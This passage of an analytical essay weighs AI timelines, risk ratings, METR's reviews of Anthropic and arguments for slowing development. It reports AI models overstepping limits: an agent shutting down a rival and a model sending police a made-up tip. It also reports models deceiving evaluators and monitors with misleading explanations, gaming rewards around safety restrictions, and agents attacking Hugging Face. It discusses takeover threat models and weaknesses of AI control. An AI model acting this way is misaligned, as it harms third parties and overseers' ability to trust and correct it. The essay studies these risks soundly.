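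The search supports the case for AI-assisted safety work, since people couldn't have done it without AI. But a Claude model was looking for misbehaviour by other Claude models, and if they share a blind spot, it would miss the same things they do. The seven-month delay is more worrying than the number of incidents, because a company that expects to correct its mistakes as it goes has to find them before it trains several more generations of models.

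Smaller failures continued. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, when it was supposed to demonstrate how to use web pages, had sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The message went to spam, and Exame notes that the instructions did not specifically rule out submitting forms. An engineer can easily add that rule, but nobody can list every rule in advance, so Anthropic tries to teach its models good judgement.

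In January, Amodei called it realistic to train Claude, within the year, to almost never violate the spirit of its constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have. Anthropic may have come close, measured by the share of conversations with a violation. But "almost never" will have to mean something much stricter once a single violation can do enormous harm.

The incidents led the companies to act. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. The year's record fits the optimists' view that people learn from failures they survive, but it doesn't show that failures will remain survivable until people have learned enough.

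### METR's review and the limits of "low"

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese trade report, traces the change to what the models did in tests meant to provoke extreme behaviour. For example, when several agents competed for resources, Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. It also misled evaluators about the quality of its work.

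Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for the rating in steps. The company thinks its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use in secret. It considers it very unlikely that the models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic says only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if there were such misalignment. The report lists limits of the analysis, including that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

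Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

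The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that its comments didn't change their conclusions. Anthropic allowed the review to appear even though it was fairly unflattering, which is some reason to trust the review.

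Low risk estimates that rely on models being unable to cause a catastrophe will become harder to defend as models improve. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned without anyone knowing, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If a later model has the same chance of being misaligned and the same safeguards, but an 80% chance of being able to cause the catastrophe, the risk rises to 4%, eighty times as high. To bring it back to 0.05% through alignment alone, the chance of severe misalignment would have to fall from one in 10 to one in 800, and someone would need tests good enough to show that it had.

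The real increase could be larger, because more capable models are harder to monitor. A low rating in August is therefore weak evidence that safety work is keeping pace. To keep pace, alignment and safeguards must improve fast enough to replace the protection that weak capabilities now provide, and METR's review gives little reason to think they have done so yet.

That protection may be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers a separate danger, that AI will speed up AI research too much. METR again agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since released a more capable model and still rates the risk from misalignment as low. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on that model's safety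 documents, tentatively accepts the rating but rejects Anthropic's decision that the model hasn't crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, saying that safety work could not otherwise keep up. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and the much faster progress since the summer, as AI began to help build its successors. Leike had made his case conditional on having enough time from the start. Anyone whose confidence in January came from Amodei's argument should now make that confidence conditional on a slowdown.

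## The case that the risk is unmanageable unless development slows

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Some people who share his timeline think the risk would remain far too high without a much longer slowdown, for two different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that current methods can't produce a superintelligence that leaves people alive, whether it arrives in 2028 or 2050, so they think a short timeline makes the problem more urgent but hardly more dangerous. The AI Futures Project sees speed as a large part of the danger. It argues that people might learn to control superintelligence, but not while companies race through the last few years of development.

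### Methods that fail at any speed

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from how companies make AI. Developers adjust a modern model's billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to tell what goals the model has.

Training for one thing can also produce a drive towards another. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and it gave them a taste for sugar because sugar helped their ancestors survive. People later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which nobody could have predicted from the rule "leave descendants". Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's drives to diverge from its developers' aims in the same way, once it is clever enough to have options it never had in training.

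People who make this case think very few of the aims an advanced AI might end up with would be best served by a world full of free and healthy people. Even without hating anyone, the AI would have reason to acquire energy and materials for its own projects and to stop people from switching it off or building a rival. They think a system far more capable than humanity would win the resulting conflict.

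The last step in their argument is that developers can practise only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and must then trust that the results hold for one that is strong enough. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but if the methods failed on that AI, nobody would survive to correct them.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't forecast a year. They think an outcome can be easier to predict than its timing, just as someone can know that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing exactly how. They are close to certain of disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. In the earlier model of safeguards, this amounts to setting r, the yearly rate at which people might complete them, near zero. Twenty years of the same research would then leave the safeguards about as unready as five years would. Extra time would help only if people used it to find very different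 methods or to become more capable themselves, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares favour research on raising human intelligence.

Much depends on how far an AI's drives would differ from what its developers intended. People have drifted from what evolution selected for, but most of them still have children and love them. Amodei's view that models absorb humanlike characters from human writing is a reason to expect a smaller difference, though a very powerful system could still do great harm if its drives were slightly wrong. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic trained its models to stop using blackmail in tests, which shows that people can correct bad behaviour in systems they can still control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had developed a devotion to their task that nobody had asked for, roughly as one would expect from the evolution analogy. Neither case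 involved an AI that could have prevented its own correction.

### A race that leaves no time for safety

The AI Futures Project first made its case in a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), about a race to superintelligence. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the developers slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. In 2026, the group estimated that events had moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

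In July 2026, much the same team restated its argument in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The team thinks companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. In its view, the companies have no adequate plan for controlling such AI because they have convinced themselves that they can work one out along the way. The leading company will have only a small lead, and it won't give that up to make its systems safer. If the race goes on like this, the team doesn't expect people to keep effective control as AI becomes superintelligent.

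The premise about leads can be checked by asking people who work at AI companies. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that Kokotajlo took a show of hands at a talk to about a hundred people, some 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, which gives one month for safety.

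In the earlier model, with AI already helping and r at 0.6 a year, one more month lowers the chance that safeguards aren't ready only from 22% to 21%, while a full year would lower it to 12%. A show of hands is weak evidence, and the audience had come to hear a prominent critic of the companies. Still, the leading company would have to use far more of its lead for safety than the audience expected before the lead made much difference.

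The team has a second fear, which better alignment research would not remove. If a company did align its AI, a tiny group of people, or one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Some of what they could do with those systems would amount to taking over the world. The team guesses that the heads of the leading companies understand this and go ahead because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals or the Chinese leadership.

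Qubit reports that members of the team put the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction at 10% to 30%. Gan took a much higher figure from the same group, a 75% chance of catastrophe, but that is the chance of any permanent loss of control, including one that leaves people alive, if development proceeds at full speed.

In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have fully automated AI research, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The two countries hold AI at the level of top human experts for most of the 2030s, according to ITmedia's Japanese report *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. From 2035 they concentrate on learning to train honest AI and verify its honesty, and they loosen the limits only afterward.

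The team set the agreement in 2029 to make the story concrete, but its forecasts have since shifted to before that date. If the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the team's November forecast suggests, an agreement two years later would probably come too late. The team doesn't expect such an agreement anyway, giving it a 3% to 15% chance, according to TIMEWELL (2026), and the most likely alternative it describes 25% to 50%. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

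Different developments would weaken the two arguments. If one careful company gained a five-year lead and agreed to use all of it for safety work, the AI Futures Project would worry much less about the race, though it would still worry about the company's power. Yudkowsky and Soares would still ask what method the company planned to use. If someone instead discovered how to read an AI's aims and set them exactly, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose most of their argument, but the AI Futures Project would still ask whose aims the AI would have.

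### Employees who want the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By 2 August, the count had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Nolan, 2026).

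In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs said they are worried about AI systems designing their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (reprinted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They also wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

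The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause. The statement therefore includes the AI Futures Project's premise about racing but not its conclusion that the race must stop. A signatory could think the risk is low today and still want a way to slow development in case it rises.

Some signatories went further when speaking for themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared AI that improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. His colleague Alex Zhao worried that governments afraid of falling behind would tolerate catastrophic risks.

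The companies mostly agreed with their staff. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. He later said that society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities. Two months earlier, *Import AI 458*, by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026), had said that slowing the technology would probably be good if the world could do it gracefully, but that companies would keep building at great speed without a coordinated slowdown. Signing a petition takes little courage when the employer helped write it, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of dissent and better evidence that people on all sides of the race see themselves as trapped in it.

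In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express the same fear privately. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, publicly agreed with him. Outsiders cannot easily check Coxon's claim about private conversations. If he is right, surveys and interviews that name their participants understate how worried the people building AI are.

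### Models that staff doubt they can release

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. It cited more than two dozen people who knew of the companies' internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some of them think researchers can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

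Reinforcement learning is part of the problem, because more capable models are better at earning the reward without doing what the test was meant to check, including by getting around their safety restrictions. Supervision is also a problem, because it relies largely on people reading the models' written reasoning, and some internal models reportedly hide how they reach an answer or write explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them.

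Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* quotes a researcher who expects models that are actually smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully", and many current safety schemes to stop working at that point. This resembles the testing step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since methods that work on a weaker AI fail on one that can fool its testers. The concern goes beyond racing, because a company with no competitors would face the same problem.

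An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the main training of a recent model to strengthen its security. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that unsafe models would be a reason to shut the companies down, but he called the fears a distraction.

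Anthropic is right that a model can do damage from inside a company, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An internal model can also speed up work on its successor, so a company that stops releasing models hasn't necessarily slowed development.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are among the thousands of people at these companies, especially since worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. But what the sources say about the models matters more than how many sources there are. If leading systems already write misleading explanations for their monitors, some of the evidence behind the companies' own low risk ratings is less reliable than it looks.

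### What people could do with more time

Both companies now accept that some slowing may be necessary. How much it would help would depend on how people used the time. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would use it to make companies' training and operations more careful, improve alignment, learn what happens inside models, and test them for longer.

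If advanced AI arrived later, more people would also be working on its risks. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for work on existential risk, has grown by about 10% to 25% a year. At that pace, it would be between two and six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Governments and other donors would have more time to notice the danger. A field six times as large wouldn't make six times as much progress, but new researchers need years of training, which extra funding can't quickly replace.

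Forethought also expects control to be easier if AI improves slowly, because the most practical safeguards use weaker, trusted AI to watch, train and contain stronger AI. If capabilities jump, the trusted AI is much weaker than the system it oversees.

Warnings are useful only if people have time to act on them. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The employees' statement came a week later, and Amodei called for a slowdown in September. By the end of November, four months after the disclosure, Anthropic had outside evaluators working inside the company, but Congress had not passed the law Amodei was proposing, and there were no new binding federal rules. If the next warning came four months before a catastrophe, the response might get about as far.

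### How a pause could make things worse

Amodei still opposes a full pause. He thinks a pause might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive people of great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves out China. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone joined. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or would notice if it couldn't.

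A pause by one country or company can easily backfire. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading developer would run a 10% risk of catastrophe if it went ahead now and a 5% risk after a year of safety work, while a less careful rival would run a 40% risk. The year is then worth taking only if the rival has less than about a 14% chance of overtaking the leader in that time (0.14 × 40% + 0.86 × 5% is about 10%). If the leader were only three months ahead, the rival would almost certainly overtake it. If the rival were nearly as careful and ran a 15% risk, the leader could accept up to a 50% chance of being overtaken. The AI Futures Project therefore wants a slowdown that binds everyone, and the employees want the tools for one in case it becomes necessary.

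A pause that binds everyone could still leave a compute overhang, with chips piling up until developers start again. Suppose developers normally double the computing power behind their best model every six months, and each doubling done on its own carries a 1% chance that the new model has a dangerous fault nobody catches. If that chance grows with the square of the number of doublings in a single jump, because the older models and methods used for oversight fall further behind, a jump of two doublings carries a 4% risk and a jump of four carries 16%.

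Without a pause, two years of progress would come in four separate doublings, with a total risk of about 4%. After a two-year pause, a developer with all the new chips could make the four doublings at once, with a 16% risk. Two years of safety research would have to cut that risk by three-quarters just to bring it down to the 4% expected without a pause.

The result depends on how the pause ends. If developers go back to single doublings afterwards, the total risk is 4% before counting any progress on safety, which would lower it. If chip production also stops during the pause, no new hardware builds up to allow a sudden jump. If the risk grows only in proportion to the jump, one large step is no worse than four small ones. So this objection is strongest against a short pause on training that leaves chipmaking alone and ends suddenly. It is much weaker against *AI 2040*, which proposes keeping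 AI at a fixed level for years and then raising the limit gradually.

Delay could also change what kind of AI people build. Today's models learn first from human writing, so they acquire a detailed understanding of human values before developers train them to act on it. Forethought contrasts this with an AI that learns only by winning strategy games, which would probably be much harder to teach what people care about. If superintelligence arrives soon, it will probably be built from today's kind of model. In twenty years, another kind might have replaced it, and might be safer or more dangerous.

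### What the future is worth if AI arrives later

Even if no AI takes over, people could end up under a permanent dictatorship, fight a terrible war, or commit themselves to bad values. Forethought estimates how the timing of AI affects those dangers, assuming that humanity avoids an AI takeover. It finds that if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035, the future is worth about 30% to 50% more than if this happens by 2027, and 55% to 90% more than if it takes until 2045.

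Two contributors, Mia and Will, each guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them. Each probability is conditional on everything above it in the table having gone well. The product is their estimate of the chance of a near-best future, assuming that nearly all the expected value lies in such futures.

| What has to go well (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of nearly everything | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
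| No other catastrophe, such as a war or engineered pandemic, ruins the future | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 14% |
| They don't fix their values too early or fail to cooperate | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Mia's guess in the first row combines two scenarios for 2027. She gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a 22% chance that a tiny group would then seize power. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining that advantage, and about a 50% chance of the same happening there. The total chance of a seizure is 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50%, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding one. By 2045, she expects the risk of an American coup to fall to 7%, but China's chance of gaining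 the advantage to rise to 50%.

The middle date does best because it avoids the worst of two problems. An early arrival would be sudden and concentrate power in a few hands, while a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence over the result. The dangers of the waiting years, such as pandemics and wars between great powers, matter surprisingly little. Postponing automation from 2027 to 2035 subtracts one percentage point in Mia's second row and one and a half in Will's.

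Forethought gives Mia's product for 2045 as 0.14, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.157. When the products are recalculated, the middle date is worth about 60% to 75% more than the late one. This range is narrower than the published one, but the order doesn't change.

Forethought calls the work a rough note and describes many of the inputs as guesses it can't fully explain. Mia's and Will's products differ by a factor of four or five. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the earliest date first. They say their main point is that people should think about the quality of the future as well as the risk of takeover.

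Whether waiting is good overall also depends on the risk of takeover, which Mia's and Will's figures leave out. Suppose, for illustration, that this risk is 40% with arrival in 2027 and 25% with arrival in 2035. Multiplying Mia's products by the chance of avoiding takeover makes the later date worth about 63% more than the earlier one, instead of about 30% more. Waiting from 2035 to 2045 is harder to justify. Even if those ten years eliminated the risk of takeover, they would be worth it on Mia's figures only if the risk in 2035 were above 43%, and on Will's only if it were above 38%. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the risk far above both thresholds.

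These figures compare worlds in which AI happens to arrive at different times, so they don't measure the effects of deliberately delaying it. In Forethought's late scenario, China gains ground during twenty years of open competition. A verified agreement between the United States and China could prevent much of that, and would remove the main reason the value falls after 2035. An American pause without China would produce the same loss sooner. The estimate is therefore a clear reason to avoid a very early arrival, but much weaker evidence about a joint slowdown that lasts until 2040.

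### The people who die while the world waits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines another drawback of delay in his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only the interests of people alive now. He argues that for them, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because without superintelligence they will all die of age or disease.

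In his simplest case, people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy young adult, they would have about 1,400 years left. Building it would therefore raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

That case compares building at once with never building. In Bostrom's other models, people can wait while safety improves, and the conclusions are less extreme. For many sets of assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

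Bostrom's approach can still favour a delay. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, a year's delay saves more people alive today than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one point, which would be enough. Amodei claims that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which would easily be enough. In the earlier model, with r at 0.1 and half of all failures catastrophic, the same rule favours waiting about twenty years, until the risk has fallen to 7%.

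Someone who accepts Bostrom's view of what matters should oppose a delay mainly if they expect safety research to achieve very little during it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current methods to achieve very little, but they conclude that nobody should build superintelligence until better methods exist. In Bostrom's simplest case, building it is still the better choice if his 1,400 years are realistic and the risk is below 97%. The disagreement then depends on whether disaster is nearly certain and whether future generations count. If they do count, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction can outweigh many years of delay.

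### Evidence that a year of delay would help

Researchers could partly measure how much a year's delay would improve safety. They could freeze a model, have outsiders count its severe failures using tests its developers have never seen, and count again after months of safety work. OpenAI's pause on its most capable models in September was an opportunity to do this, and the results would be more informative if an independent group published them.

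The tests would have to be very large. If safety work halves a failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, a test of 10,000 runs would probably find one failure or none in either case. A million runs would find about 100 failures before the work and 50 after, a large enough difference to trust.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect safety methods to work on weak systems and fail on strong ones, so success on the frozen model wouldn't answer them. A better test is whether the methods developed during the pause also work on later models. A company could train two versions of its next model, one with those methods and one without, and compare them before anyone makes new repairs. If the version trained with the methods fails half as often, and the benefit is as large in the generation after that, the extra time is producing safety improvements that last. If the benefit shrinks with each generation,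 more time with the same methods will do little to make a superintelligence safe.

The case for slowing development also depends on whether safety researchers lack time or resources. If doubling a team's staff and computing power let it learn in six months what would otherwise take a year, companies could get much of the benefit of a slowdown without any delay by moving resources from capability research to safety. The case for slowing down would be much stronger if the extra resources barely helped because experiments take months to run or each one depends on the results of the last.

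What happens after a pause would help show how dangerous pausing is. If the first model trained afterwards were far above the previous trend, that would be evidence that hardware and ideas had piled up, as critics predict. If it improved on its predecessor by about the usual amount, the pause would have delayed dangerous systems without making the next step larger. Observers could also check whether less careful rivals had caught up during the pause. A trial of a few months would probably reveal the effect on rivals first, since Kokotajlo's audience expected a lead of only about three months.

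## What acting on both beliefs would require

Even a trial slowdown takes months, and a person who expects transformative AI within about five years has few to spare. If that person also thinks feasible action can make the risk low, they are partly predicting what people will do in those years, and anyone can compare that prediction with what companies and governments are already doing.

### Five requirements

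Suppose Nadia runs an AI company and thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. She says the risk is manageable. She can't know whether her precautions are enough until she has decided how much risk is too much. Because other people share the risk, she should also tell them what that limit is.

Her precautions also have to be ready in time. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the AI has a 24% chance of coming by the end of 2028. A safety plan that takes five years would finish too late half the time, so she needs one that achieves something useful within two years.

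The plan may fail, and Nadia will be most tempted to overlook a failure when a new model is almost finished and customers are waiting for it. She should therefore write down now which results would show that the plan isn't working. She also needs to be able to respond to those results by stopping or slowing down, which requires finances and contracts that can survive a long delay and somebody with the authority to order one. Because Nadia has a fortune at stake, people without a financial interest should check whether the plan is working.

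The list changes if Nadia means that the risk is already low. She doesn't need an urgent plan to reduce it, but she depends more on warning signs and outside checks, because her claim is about the present and each new model could make it false. The low risk rating that METR accepted for Anthropic's models could become false in the same way. She may never have to stop development, but she would still need to be able to, since she might have only a few months between learning that she was wrong and training the next model.

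### Limits without numbers

None of the three leading companies has published the probability of catastrophe it would accept. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below "acceptable levels", which it didn't quantify. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

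Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In the version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to the second list on its own. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. So the company still judges what is acceptable, but it makes that judgment anew in each report.

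The new policy also allows Anthropic to go ahead when the risk from the industry as a whole is high. Anthropic can justify this by arguing that its own models add little to a danger that exists anyway, but it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and an independent trust must approve. Each company can be right that it adds little risk, even when the combined risk is large. If ten companies each add a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total is almost 10%.

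The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined the severe harm it was meant to prevent as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but set no acceptable probability for it. When Google DeepMind announced the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it promised to show before a launch how it had reduced such risks to manageable levels, which leaves open what "manageable" means.

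Regulators can set a risk limit even when the risk is hard to measure. The American nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per reactor in 10,000 years, although such accidents are too rare to count directly. Many officials can also name a limit for AI, most often below 1%. AI companies could say that nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough for a number to mean anything, but they more likely give none because it would be awkward in court and in the press. Giving one would use none of their computing power and reveal no technical secrets to rivals.

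### Warning signs that companies read for themselves

Anthropic has defined one warning sign quite precisely. It considers AI research dangerously automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to speed up further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring two years' worth of progress, an 81-fold gain.

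METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) soon tested the warning sign. It estimated progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be clearly below the threshold or clearly above it. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already, but Anthropic decided that it had not.

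Both sides could be acting in good faith, because the policy doesn't specify whose view prevails when the evidence is uncertain. Anthropic could have specified in advance that it would treat the threshold as crossed once an outside estimate reached two, or once the range included two. Crossing it wouldn't stop development, but it would require Anthropic to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, and to delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up.

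OpenAI's 2025 framework set a much higher threshold for halting development, which is reached when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A company could pass Anthropic's threshold long before it reached OpenAI's. DeepMind runs early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level, which is sensible if models improve a lot between tests.

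Companies can also change the tests meant to warn them of danger. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including the tests that would warn of it, before it trained models at the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic released its first model at the third level in May 2025, it had described the fourth in general terms but had not published the detailed tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic had learned a lot in two years, and a company should be able to improve a bad test. But a test does little to constrain a company if the company can replace it just as a model is about to fail.

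### A shared measure of progress

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, the measure Pachocki had suggested.

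A language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text. Loss measures how badly it does this. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next piece as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after this stage of training.

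A speed limit based on loss has serious gaps. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so a limit on loss alone would have missed that progress.

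Companies also divide text into pieces differently, so their models' losses per piece are not directly comparable. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 500 units. If one company divides the page into 250 pieces and the other into 200, the losses per piece are 2 and 2.5, and the second model looks worse. Companies could correct for this by measuring loss per character on the same hidden texts, but someone would have to keep those texts out of everybody's training data.

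A limit on computing power would be easier to check but has a similar weakness. Kaplan reports that better algorithms have contributed most to recent progress, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold above which California's 2025 frontier AI law applies. Tests of what models can do would be the most direct measure, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

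A limit based on a combination of loss, computing power and test scores would be harder to evade than one based on any single measure. Kaplan and Pachocki's exchange matters mostly because two rivals have published figures they would normally keep secret. They haven't yet agreed on a limit, or on what a company must be able to do before it exceeds one.

### Plans and delays

The companies' safety plans have few deadlines. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals but says they are not hard commitments. If it misses a goal, it promises only to try not to weaken the goal for that reason.

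In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives a rough idea of its priorities. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the figures, states that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and taken part in more than 90%. It also states that safety work took 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development in one week of July. That week may not be typical, and some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. Still, the policy that reduced the risk to 8% in Gan's model gave safety research nearly all the computing power. Anthropic would have to increase safety's share greatly to come close to that policy, and it expects the figures to change if the industry agrees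 to slow down.

Companies have shown they can delay a model. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. It wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

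Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that these measures mean much. Outsiders never saw the original training date, Anthropic decides when the extra work is finished, and its commercial products came out as usual. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. But Anthropic had also disclosed, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

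Six weeks is half of the three-month lead that Kokotajlo's audience expected the leading company to have, and more than they thought it would give up for safety. If Anthropic's lead is that short, the six-week delay could be a real sacrifice, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic could stop for a year. A company that easily manages a short delay might find a long one impossible because investors, customers and staff would leave.

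### What outsiders can check

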